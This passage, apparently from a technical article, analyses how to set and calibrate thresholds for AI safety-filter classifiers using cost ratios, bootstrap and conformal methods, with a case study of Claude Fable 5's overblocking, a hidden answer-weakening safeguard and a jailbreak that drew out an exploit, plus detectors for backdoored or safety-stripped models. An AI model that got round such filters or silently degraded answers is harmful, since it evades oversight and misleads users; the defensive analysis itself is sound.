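where TPR and FPR are the first rule's true-positive and false-positive rates and the primes mark the other rule's. If the other rule flags no more legitimate prompts than the first, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so it cannot catch more attacks.

Both approaches therefore choose from the same set of operating points, and every false-block budget implies a cost ratio. In the normal model, a 1% budget puts the threshold at 2.33, where L is 14.7. Since 999/14.7 is about 68, an operator with that budget in effect treats one missed attack as being as bad as 68 false blocks.

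The approaches lead to different thresholds when attacks become more common. If prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, an operator who keeps the ratio at 68 should lower the threshold until it flags 8% of legitimate prompts and 86% of attacks. An operator who limits false blocks to 1% of legitimate prompts leaves the threshold unchanged, and the implied ratio falls to about 7.

The cost rule works better when losses are bounded and countable, as with card fraud. It requires an estimate of prevalence and scores that behave like likelihood ratios, at least near the threshold. A false-alarm budget requires neither, and it suits cases where false alarms are the main constraint, such as when reviewers can read only so many flagged conversations or users will leave if too many requests fail. An operator can also check whether a filter stays within its budget using only legitimate prompts.

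Neither weighing misses against false blocks nor setting a false-block budget works well when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. The expected harm from a miss is the damage multiplied by the chance that one answer brings it about, and experts may disagree about each by several orders of magnitude. In the normal model, someone who considers a miss as bad as 1,000 false blocks would flag 10.6% of legitimate prompts, while someone who considers it as bad as a million would flag 93%, which amounts to not offering the service. A budget lets these two people agree on a false-block rate without resolving their disagreement. But a 1% budget lets 43% of attacks through, which is too many when a miss could be catastrophic.

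If the harm is that severe, a cap on misses is easier to defend than a cap on false blocks. However, catching 95% of attacks in this model means flagging 20% of legitimate prompts, and the cap depends on having harmful examples that resemble future attacks. The other option is to block nearly all prompts on the dangerous subject and apply an ordinary cap on false blocks to the rest of the traffic.

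People who disagree about how many false blocks are as bad as one miss can still agree on some decisions. *Cost Curves* (2006) discusses comparing classifiers whose relative merits depend on the cost ratio, and notes that one often needs to know only which side of a crossing point the ratio lies on. Two people who value a miss at 1,000 and at a million false blocks may well agree on which guard model to buy, but they will still disagree about where to set its threshold.

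### From threshold error to harm

Now suppose the operator estimates the threshold from a calibration set of 1,000 legitimate prompts, with a target false-positive rate of 1% and scores that follow the same normal model. The realised false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution, with a central 95% range of 0.48% to 1.70%. Each rate in that range corresponds to a threshold, and therefore to a detection rate.

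| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection | False blocks per million | Missed attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold lands high | 2.59 | 0.48% | 46% | 4,800 | 536 |
| On target | 2.33 | 1.00% | 57% | 9,990 | 431 |
| Threshold lands low | 2.12 | 1.70% | 65% | 17,000 | 352 |

Two operators with the same guard model, traffic and stated policy could end up with the thresholds at opposite ends of this table. The one with the lower threshold would block 12,200 more legitimate requests per million, and the other would miss 184 more attacks. Stopping one more attack would add about 35 false blocks at the high threshold and about 114 at the low threshold.

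Total harm varies much less than its distribution between legitimate users and victims of attacks. If one missed attack does as much harm as 68 false blocks, which makes the 1% target the best one, total harm at the target is equivalent to about 39,200 false blocks per million. It is 4% to 5% higher at the two ends of the range and a little over 1% higher on average across all calibration samples, as expected near a minimum, where the total changes slowly. An operator who cares only about the total therefore needs no more than 1,000 prompts, but that is too few for the people affected at either end, because a gain to legitimate users does nothing for the victims of the extra attacks.

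The flatness disappears if the target itself is wrong. Suppose a miss is really as bad as 1,000 false blocks, but the operator still aims for 1%. A threshold that lands too high then adds the equivalent of about 100,000 false blocks per million, while one that lands too low saves about 72,000.

### When a margin is justified

The usual argument for a safety margin is that a missed attack is worse than a false block, so an operator who is unsure of the threshold should set it lower. This is right in some cases, but in others it means counting the harm of a missed attack twice.

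Lowering the threshold makes sense when the filter must meet a fixed requirement. Suppose an operator has promised that the filter will catch at least 57% of attacks, which in the normal model means the threshold must not exceed 2.33. A threshold calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate will exceed 2.33 about half the time. To keep the promise with 95% confidence, the operator has to set the threshold at a lower-ranked calibration score, which causes more false blocks. How many more depends on the number of calibration prompts.

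| Calibration prompts | Score to use for 95% confidence | Average false-positive rate | Extra false blocks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6th-highest | 3.0% | 19,800 |
| 1,000 | 16th-highest | 1.6% | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 118th-highest | 1.2% | 1,800 |

The margin is roughly proportional to the threshold's standard error, so it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. More calibration data therefore reduces the number of legitimate requests the filter has to block.

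The relative harm of the two errors also determines how confident to be that the threshold is not too high. If each unit too high does k times as much harm as each unit too low, the best margin leaves a 1/(1 + k) chance of ending up too high, because at that point a small further shift gains as much as it loses. For k = 19, the chance is 5% and the margin is about 1.6 standard errors. For k = 99, the chance is 1% and the margin is about 2.3 standard errors.

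If the operator has set the threshold by the cost rule, it already accounts for the unequal costs of false blocks and missed attacks. Near that point, setting the threshold slightly too high does about as much damage as setting it slightly too low. In the normal model, the remaining correction for a threshold with standard error σ is (τ − 1.25)σ². With 1,000 prompts and the 1% threshold, this correction raises the threshold by a negligible 0.015, towards fewer false blocks.

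Either kind of formula accounts only for the error from a finite calibration sample. Attackers choose their prompts, and nobody has a sample of the attacks they will invent later. A margin against those future attacks has to be based on judgement or adversarial testing, and it will usually be much wider than one computed from a standard error.

### Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a threshold set with a deliberate safety margin is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. Anthropic gave vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic called the tuning conservative and said fewer than 5% of sessions involved any such fallback.

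For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign but that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. The company says that a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also says that many jailbreaks are weak, so an attacker who gets around the classifier in a minor way reaches only the harmless requests in the margin. In a later post, Anthropic listed examples of these requests, including scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and confirmed that it can adjust the margin's size. Neither post gives a figure for the size or explains how the company chose it.

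Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, a benchmark of known attack tasks in which a model builds exploits for a browser engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so this detection rate applies to whole runs and is weak evidence of how often the filter would flag a single request.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, with little attempt to separate dangerous ones from harmless ones. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because its tests suggested that the new model could give a skilled attacker help unavailable elsewhere. Knowledge that helps an attacker is also used in vaccine research, and a determined attacker can phrase a request as ordinary science.

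Users objected at once. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relayed complaints from customers and researchers that a fallback could come on the first turn. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the overblocking had become a running joke and some users had seen sessions stop mid-task.

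The 5% figure also means different things for different users because session lengths vary. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that a session may be one question or an agent's eight-hour run with hundreds of calls. If each call has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of 200-call runs will have at least one, compared with 0.1% of single-call sessions.

On launch day, Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would be blocked at first and that the company wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could. The alternative Anthropic described was to launch weeks or months later with better classifiers. Compared with that delay, a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 lost little, since Opus was the best generally available Claude model before the launch, and everyone else gained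 earlier access to the new model. The argument is weaker for a programmer whose work was interrupted halfway.

Anthropic initially made the opposite trade with a hidden safeguard in Fable, which weakened answers to some requests about building frontier language models without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrow and cause very few false positives. Telling users that a filter has acted may therefore require a wider margin, with more false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

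The cyber filter changed next. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything in the report. If so, this miss did very little harm by Elkan's measure, while the suspension that followed did a great deal. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

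In August, by contrast, the biology filter became less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, made new training data from them and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology-related fallbacks, in which a question is sent to another model, fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

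Neither change was a threshold adjustment. Retraining gives legitimate and harmful prompts new scores, which changes every available operating point, including the one in use. Under the normal model, raising the threshold alone to cut false blocks by 85% from a 1% rate would reduce detection from 57% to 32%. A retrained classifier could make the same cut and still catch 57% of harmful prompts if it increased the distance between the two groups' average scores from 2.5 to about 3.1 standard deviations.

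It is impossible to tell from the 85% figure which of these is closer to what happened in August. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it published no miss rate from before or after the change. The 85% figure also counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. And because Anthropic redrew the line between permitted and restricted biology, some of the fall reflects a change of policy and would have occurred even if the classifier had become no better at telling prompts apart.

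### Who pays for the margin

False blocks fall mainly on people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, which an average false-positive rate doesn't show. If biology makes up 1% of legitimate prompts, a filter that blocks all of them and no other legitimate prompts still meets a 1% false-positive target. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks and advises against using Fable for professional biology.

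Some wrongly blocked users are also charged money. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any answer appears. It says this is a way to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories it bills this way. Cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage are free. If a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and whatever the model had already written, plus the replacement answer from Opus. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

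Missed attacks harm people who may never have used the service, such as the patients of a hospital that loses its computers to ransomware. Unlike blocked customers, these victims cannot complain about a threshold. Customer pressure therefore pushes thresholds up, and only caution by the operator or a government pushes them down.

Vetting can reduce false blocks for legitimate specialists without loosening the filter for everyone. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic invites security teams and life scientists to apply for advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes. The likelihood-ratio rule supports a higher threshold for vetted users. If attacks are a hundred times rarer among them, blocking one of their prompts requires evidence a hundred times stronger, which puts their threshold 1.84 standard deviations higher in the normal model. However, a missed attack may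 do more harm, since a vetted account in the wrong hands gives access to the most dangerous capabilities. Vetting also does nothing for students or independent researchers who cannot get through it.

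## What can the bootstrap say about a threshold, and when does it mislead?

For any guard model, the Beta law gives the spread of false-positive rates that a calibration set of a given size can produce. There is no such general formula for missed attacks, because the number a threshold lets through depends on how harmful prompts score near it. The normal model can illustrate the effect, but the operator of a real filter has only a list of scores.

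The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, estimates how much a threshold would vary from one calibration set to another. It uses the existing calibration set as a stand-in for the population, draws new calibration sets from it, and records how much the resulting thresholds differ.

### The procedure

Suppose an operator scores 1,000 legitimate calibration prompts and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A separate test set contains both legitimate and harmful prompts.

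1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from the calibration set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Set the threshold again on this resample by the same rule, here at its tenth-highest score.
3. Apply the new threshold to the test set and record the false-positive rate and the miss rate.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times.
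5. Report the middle 95% of each rate.

This version varies only the calibration set. To include measurement error, the operator also resamples the test set in each round, drawing legitimate and harmful prompts separately. Step 2 should also include any other choice the operator made by looking at the calibration data. The operator has to split the data into calibration and test sets before resampling, because otherwise copies of the same prompt end up in both sets and the filter looks better than it is.

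The bootstrap result shows how widely the error rates scatter, but not whether the actual threshold is too high or too low. If the 1,000 prompts happened to include too many odd ones, every resample is drawn from that same skewed set, and only fresh data can reveal the problem.

### Fixing the threshold or setting it again

Many researchers skip step 2. They set the threshold once, resample only the test set and report the spread of the measured rates. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) did this in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* for seven detectors of machine-written text, which are not safety filters but use thresholds in the same way. For each combination of detector, dataset and text generator, they set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 500 human-written texts and tested it on 2,000 others. They then resampled the test texts 2,000 times without resetting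 the threshold or refitting anything else.

On news articles, one detector flagged 4.7% of human texts, with an interval of 3.8% to 5.6%. That interval is fair for this particular threshold, but it does not cover the rates that the same method would give with a different 500 calibration texts, which vary more widely. Across all 63 combinations, the standard detectors' false-positive rates run from 2.9% to 7.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points. Measurement error on 2,000 texts would alone produce a standard deviation of only 0.49 points. Adding the error from setting the threshold on 500 texts raises the predicted figure to 1.09, close to the observed one even though the detectors share texts and so are not independent. For about a third of the 63 rates, an interval of the published width would not include the 5% target.

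This also affects comparisons. Li and colleagues tested whether limiting how far any single word can lower a text's score improves detectors, and they calibrated the standard and modified versions separately. In one combination, the modification raised detection of unedited machine text from 55.1% to 64.7%. But the standard version's threshold happened to flag 2.9% of human texts and the modified version's flagged 6.7%, so part of the gain probably comes from a looser threshold. At a 1% target, where the two false-positive rates were almost equal, the gain was 3.1 points.

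Each kind of interval is valid for a different purpose. Resampling the test set is enough for an operator who wants to know how a threshold already in place performs. Someone who claims that a method achieves 5%, or who plans to recalibrate every month, needs to set the threshold again in each resample, as Ali and colleagues did to get BioFirewall's interval of 2% to 91%.

An interval that treats the threshold as fixed leaves out more uncertainty when the calibration set is smaller. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for models secretly trained to reason towards an attacker's answer when an image contains a hidden trigger. The detector scores the model's written reasoning, and its threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores of 50 clean examples. If that puts the threshold at the third-highest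 score, the Beta law gives a false-positive rate between 1.3% and 13.7%. If the rate were then measured on 200 clean examples, about four fifths of the variance would come from setting the threshold, and a bootstrap of the test set alone would miss that share.

### Resampling the highest scores

A resample contains only scores that were in the original set. In the middle of the distribution this hardly matters, but a strict threshold depends on the few highest scores. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is the second-highest score. In resamples of those 200 prompts, it lands as follows:

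| The resampled threshold is the original set's | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 26% |
| Second-highest | 33% |
| Third-highest | 21% |
| Fourth-highest | 11% |
| Fifth-highest or lower | 9% |

Thousands of resamples therefore produce only a few different thresholds, none above the highest score. If the operator reads the false-positive rates off the 200 calibration scores, the bootstrap range is 0% to 2.5%, compared with an exact range of 0.12% to 2.75%. The upper ends agree fairly well, but the bootstrap's lower end is misleading because even a threshold at the highest score flags some legitimate traffic. With 1,000 prompts, the ranges agree better. The bootstrap range is 0.4% to 1.7%, and the exact range is 0.48% to 1.70%.

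The missing high thresholds matter more for the detection rate, which is what the operator needed the bootstrap for. Without them, the bootstrap understates how high the miss rate could be. Suppose scores follow the normal model and the highest of the 200 scores sits at its average position, with 0.5% of legitimate prompts above it. The filter then detects at least 47% of attacks at every resampled threshold. But another calibration set could easily have produced a threshold that only 0.12% of legitimate prompts exceed, and at that threshold the filter detects 30% of attacks.

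Resampling the test set has a similar weakness when few test prompts score above the threshold. An exact binomial range avoids this weakness by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The table compares the two methods for a fixed threshold and 200 legitimate test prompts.

| Test prompts flagged | Bootstrap 95% range | Exact binomial 95% range |
|---|---|---|
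| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | 0% to 1.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

If a filter flags nothing in the test set, it flags nothing in any resample, so the bootstrap range for its flag rate has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. With ten flags, the bootstrap range roughly agrees with the exact binomial range. For a plain false-positive rate on independent prompts, there is no reason to use the bootstrap, because the exact range is easier to compute and more reliable.

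Tied scores cause another kind of false certainty. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration prompts have a recorded score of exactly 1.00, the maximum, and the target is 1%. The threshold is then 1.00 in practically every resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. But the filter flags nothing if the rule is "above the threshold", and about 3% of legitimate prompts if the rule is "at or above". The interval does not reflect this difference, because every resample draws from the same rounded scores.

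### Resampling users instead of prompts

The procedure above treats prompts as independent. If several come from the same user, conversation or template, the operator should resample whole groups rather than individual prompts. Li and colleagues did this with their test data, where each human text came with up to 25 machine-written and edited versions.

In the earlier example of 100 different prompts with ten copies of each, the exact range was 0.03% to 3.6%. An operator who resamples the 1,000 copies individually gets 0% to 1%, because the threshold almost always lands on one of the two highest-scoring prompts. Resampling the 100 groups instead gives 0% to 3%, which is much closer to the exact range.

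Grouping does not help if there are too few groups. BioFirewall's three templates, for instance, allow only ten different resamples. The operator also has to know what the groups are. Two accounts may belong to one person, and thousands of unconnected people may paste the same prompt from a website.

### Smoothed bootstraps and smaller resamples

The smoothed bootstrap is one of two standard statistical fixes for the problem with extreme scores. It adds a little random noise to each resampled score, so a threshold can fall between the observed scores or above the highest one. For guard models, it makes sense to add the noise to log-odds, since noise on a probability of 0.99 can push it above 1.

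It is hard to decide how much noise to add. For 200 bell-shaped scores, a common rule of thumb is to add noise with 0.37 times their standard deviation. In the normal model, this widens the distribution and moves the 1% threshold from 2.33 to 2.48, where the true false-positive rate is 0.66%. Shrinking the noisy scores back to their original spread fixes this for a bell curve. But scores from real guard models often have irregular tails, with a clump of security questions at one score and a few odd translations at another. Smoothing fills the gaps with invented scores, and the operator can't check whether real prompts would score there.

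The other repair is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m prompts from the original n, with m smaller than n. In an ordinary resample, the highest original score appears 63% of the time, however large the set. If m is a small fraction of n, it rarely appears, and the resamples behave more like fresh data. Smaller resamples also make the results vary more, so the operator has to scale the spread down, usually by √(m/n).

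The m-out-of-n bootstrap works well in theory, but it is least useful when data are scarce. For each resample to have ten prompts above a 1% threshold, m has to be about 1,000 and n many thousands. With that much data, the ordinary bootstrap gives a good answer at a 1% target. For stricter targets, the answer can depend noticeably on m, and there is no firm rule for choosing m. Neither repair adds information about prompts that score higher than any in the calibration set.

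### Thresholds that maximise a measure of performance

Some developers have no target false-positive rate and pick whichever threshold gives the best result on labelled data. They often maximise F1 or Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Maximising J gives the miss rate and the false-positive rate equal weight, so at 0.1% prevalence one missed attack counts as much as 999 false blocks. In the normal model, the resulting threshold flags 10.6% of legitimate prompts. F1 depends directly on prevalence. As harmful prompts become rarer, false alarms outnumber detections and the F1-optimal threshold rises, so a threshold tuned on a benchmark that is half harmful will usually be too low for live traffic.

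A threshold chosen to maximize J is hard to estimate precisely because J changes very little near its peak, so small sampling variations can move the peak a long way. For smoothly varying scores, the error in the peak's location shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The ordinary bootstrap misestimates this error even in very large samples. The m-out-of-n bootstrap estimates it correctly, but the spread has to be scaled by a cube root instead of a square root.

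A study of consumer lending gives some idea of how much thresholds can vary. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, took one model's predicted probabilities of default and found the best threshold in each of 500 bootstrap samples, at each of five default rates between 0.1% and 6.6%. F1-optimal thresholds ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Much of that range comes from the changing default rate, not sampling error. But even at the lowest default rate, where only 42 of about 42,000 borrowers defaulted, the thresholds were widely scattered and many were above 0.70. Thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, and therefore J, ranged from 0.02 to 0.19.

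Nikolopoulos recommends a new family of measures instead and describes the resulting thresholds as stable. Relative to their average, those thresholds varied at least as much as the F1-optimal ones, with a coefficient of variation of 0.35 to 0.52 against 0.34. They looked steadier because they were small, averaging between 0.01 and 0.04. Whether a move from 0.01 to 0.02 is minor depends on how many borrowers have scores between the two, just as it does for a filter with crowded scores.

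A threshold chosen in this way also looks better on the data that chose it than it will on new data. An extreme case allows an exact calculation. Suppose a guard model is worthless, so that harmful and legitimate prompts have the same distribution of scores and J is really zero at every threshold. A developer tests it on n prompts of each kind and picks the threshold with the highest J. The average value of that maximum is

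(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / 2n

which is 0.116 for 50 prompts of each kind and 0.060 for 200. The worthless model seems to catch attacks at a rate 6 to 12 points higher than its rate of false alarms, purely because the developer searched for the luckiest threshold. A better model usually gains less from the search, because fewer thresholds are close to the best.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure it on another. If there are too few prompts to split, the bootstrap can estimate the optimism. In each round, the developer chooses the best threshold on the resample, then measures J at that threshold on both the resample and the original data. The developer then subtracts the average difference between the two from the original result.

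Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a detector's cut-offs by leaving out one model at a time. The detector scans a whole language model, not individual prompts, for signs that someone has removed its safety training. It measures how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations (σ), and passes models that score above 3.5σ. Messenger set that pass mark using the same 14 models used for evaluation. By the published scores, the original cut-offs classify 11 of the 14 in line with their labels. When Messenger classified each model using cut-offs recomputed from the other 13, the number fell to 10. The drop is small, but the pass mark moved between 2.97σ and 4.55σ depending on which model was left out.

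### How likely one verdict is to change

A range of error rates describes the filter as a whole, but a person whose prompt it blocked might reasonably ask whether the same filter would have allowed the prompt if calibrated on other data.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, work out a probability of this kind for out-of-distribution detectors, which flag images unlike those in a reference set. They resample the reference set 200 times, compute the image's score each time and take the standard deviation T of those scores. If s is the original score, t the threshold and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

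P(verdict flips) ≈ Φ(−|s − t| / T)

An image that scores 0.2 below the threshold has a 2% chance of a different verdict if T is 0.1, and a 31% chance if T is 0.4. For the detector analysed, T is roughly the spread of the most similar class of reference images, measured in the direction of the new image, divided by the square root of the number of images in that class. In one collection of skin-lesion images, the classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 images. If the spread were the same in each class, T would be almost eight times as large for a verdict that depended on the smallest class as for one that depended on the largest.

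The detectors' own scores are a poor guide to how stable their verdicts are. People often read a high score as a sign of uncertainty, but nine of the 11 common scores that Lee and Kang examined tended to be higher for images whose verdicts were more stable. A stable verdict can also be inaccurate, since a detector can give the same wrong verdict in every resample.

Lee and Kang keep the threshold fixed and let the score vary. In safety filters, it is more common for the guard model to be fixed and the threshold uncertain, which makes the calculation simpler. Suppose the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores, and 12 of those scores are higher than a particular prompt's, so the filter lets the prompt through. About 24% of resamples would contain fewer than ten scores above the prompt's, and the filter would then flag it. If 20 calibration scores were higher than the prompt's,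 the chance would fall to 0.5%. Roughly 1% of legitimate traffic has more than a 5% chance of getting a different verdict in a resample, which is about the same share as the filter flags in total.

Verdicts on whole models can be just as fragile. Messenger based each score on only 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and resampled the pairs 1,000 times. For 26 of the 42 scores (three for each of 14 models), the 95% interval included the 3.5σ pass mark. The median interval was 3.4σ wide, almost as large as the pass mark. These intervals leave out the uncertainty in the pass mark.

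Messenger suggests judging models by the lower end of the interval. On the harmful-content score, that would fail the two tampered models that the scanner had wrongly passed. It would also fail five of the seven ordinary instruction-tuned models, including four that had passed before. An operator cannot tell from a wide interval which models are safe, and using its lower end only replaces missed tampering with false alarms on ordinary models.

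The intervals need caution. One model scored 8.37σ, above its interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ. Messenger explains that the scanner picks the direction in which the two groups of prompts are furthest apart, which inflates the score. That doesn't explain why two models without safety training scored slightly below their intervals. When an interval excludes its own estimate, it is a sign that resampling has shifted the scores as well as spreading them out.

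### When an unstable threshold does little harm

In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that the chosen threshold varied across random splits of the data but accuracy did not. Their method samples eight continuations of a language model's unfinished reasoning and stops the reasoning early if enough of them agree on an answer. The threshold is the share that must agree, chosen from five values between 0.5 and 1. For each dataset, they chose the threshold on a random half and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times.

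For one model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the most common threshold, 0.75, was chosen in only 44 of the 100 splits, but accuracy on the test halves had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points. Randomly choosing which 250 problems to test would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the changing threshold added no noticeable variation. Across all the models and both datasets, the standard deviations were between 1.2 and 3.0 points, again about what the random choice of test problems would produce.

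The reason is that accuracy was almost the same at the competing thresholds. For another model, it was 91.4% at 0.75, 0.875 and 1. Other results did change. Raising that model's threshold from 0.75 to 1 cut the share of reasoning it saved from 76% to 69%. On a smaller set of science questions, the saving had a standard deviation of up to 11.3 points between splits. The paper's estimate of false triggers, based on 43 problems the model had failed in every full attempt, was 7% at 0.75 and zero at 0.875, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would have missed.

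## What do conformal methods guarantee about a threshold?

The bootstrap estimates how much a threshold's error rates might vary, but the estimate is poor when few calibration prompts have high scores. Conformal methods instead let the operator set a limit for one error rate, then find a threshold that provably keeps the rate within it. This guarantee holds for any guard model and any sample size, as long as future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. However, the usual proof covers only the average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the error rate can still exceed the limit with the one set the operator has.

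### The conformal p-value

A conformal p-value ranks a new prompt against known legitimate ones. Given the scores of n legitimate calibration prompts, a new prompt x with score s(x) has the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s(x)) / (n + 1)

If three of 1,000 calibration prompts score at least as high as a new prompt x, its p-value p(x) is 4/1,001, or about 0.4%. The filter flags x when p(x) ≤ α, where α is the target false-positive rate.

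To prove that this rule flags at most a share α of legitimate prompts, suppose that the new prompt is legitimate and that it and the calibration prompts are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of any outcome, which is true of independent draws from the same traffic. If no scores tie, the new prompt is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (the highest score) to n + 1. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the filter flags it when its rank is at most α(n + 1). Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1), which gives

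P(p(X) ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Ties make the rule more cautious. The formula places a new prompt below every calibration prompt with the same score, which can only raise its p-value and make a flag less likely.

With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, α(n + 1) is 10.01, so the filter flags a prompt if it would rank in the top ten of 1,001, which means it scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. Vovk's spam-filter rule gives the same threshold. The p-value therefore only sets a cutoff in the existing ranking and doesn't make the filter any better at telling attacks from legitimate prompts.

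A p-value of 1% also does not mean that the prompt has a 1% chance of being legitimate. In the normal model used earlier, with one attack per thousand requests, about 95% of the prompts with p-values of 1% or less are legitimate, because legitimate prompts are so much more common than attacks.

### The average guarantee and the stricter one

The probability in that proof covers two random draws, the calibration set and the new prompt. Write R for the realised false-positive rate of the threshold that a particular calibration set produces. The chance of flagging a new legitimate prompt is the average of R over all possible calibration sets, so what the proof establishes is

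E[R] ≤ α

Once the operator has set the threshold, R is a fixed but unknown number, and it applies to the next million legitimate prompts whether or not it is near α. By the Beta law, R is above 1% for 46% of calibration sets of 1,000 prompts. The guarantee still holds because it limits only the average of R over calibration sets, and lower values from the other sets keep that average at or below α.

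This is enough for a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of separate filters, each on its own sample, and cares about the total number of false blocks. It is less use to an operator with one filter, who can't offset a bad draw with anyone else's good one. That operator needs a different statement:

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the share of calibration sets, such as 5%, for which the operator accepts a rate above the target α. The binomial sum behind the Beta law gives the probability that R exceeds α when the threshold is the j-th highest score, and the operator picks the largest j that keeps this probability at or below δ. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the probability is 2.9% for the fifth-highest score and 6.6% for the sixth-highest, so the operator picks the fifth-highest for 95% confidence. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) turns this calculation into a planning tool that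 takes a limit and a confidence level and returns the least conservative rank that satisfies both.

Statisticians also study this problem as Neyman–Pearson classification. They look for the rule that misses the fewest attacks among those whose false-positive rate stays below α with probability at least 1 − δ. When the guard model is fixed, that rule is the lowest qualifying threshold, which is again the fifth-highest score.

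The two guarantees also differ in the smallest sample they can use. The average guarantee requires α(n + 1) to be at least 1, or 99 prompts for a 1% target (α = 0.01). The stricter one requires (1 − α)ⁿ to be at most δ, because even the highest calibration score may be too low a threshold. At the same target and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that takes 299 prompts. For a 0.1% target, the minimums rise to 999 and 2,995. With fewer prompts, only a threshold that flags nothing meets the guarantee.

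The last column of this table shows how much the stricter rule reduces detection at a 1% target, calculated with the normal model. Under the average guarantee, the false-positive rate averages 1% in every row, and detection at that rate is 57%.

| Legitimate calibration prompts | Threshold for the average guarantee | Threshold for 95% confidence | Average false-positive rate at 95% confidence | Detection at that rate |
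|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | None | – | – |
| 299 | 3rd-highest | Highest | 0.33% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest | 5th-highest | 0.50% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest | 84th-highest | 0.84% | 54% |

With 1,000 calibration prompts and one attack per thousand requests, the stricter rule flags about 5,000 fewer legitimate requests per million and lets through about 100 more attacks. The rule that statisticians would call conservative therefore gives an attack's victims less protection. An operator who wanted 95% confidence of catching at least 57% of attacks had to lower the threshold to the sixteenth-highest score.

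### Risk control

Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee from single yes-or-no errors to other losses. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises. If R̂(τ) is the average loss on the calibration set at threshold τ, the method chooses the lowest τ for which

(n·R̂(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next example, whose loss is still unknown, so the method assumes the largest possible loss. If the operator knew all n + 1 losses, the lowest threshold that kept their average within α would be no higher than the chosen one. By exchangeability, the next example's expected loss at that threshold is at most α, and raising the threshold to the chosen one cannot increase it. For ordinary false blocks, the formula again gives the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores.

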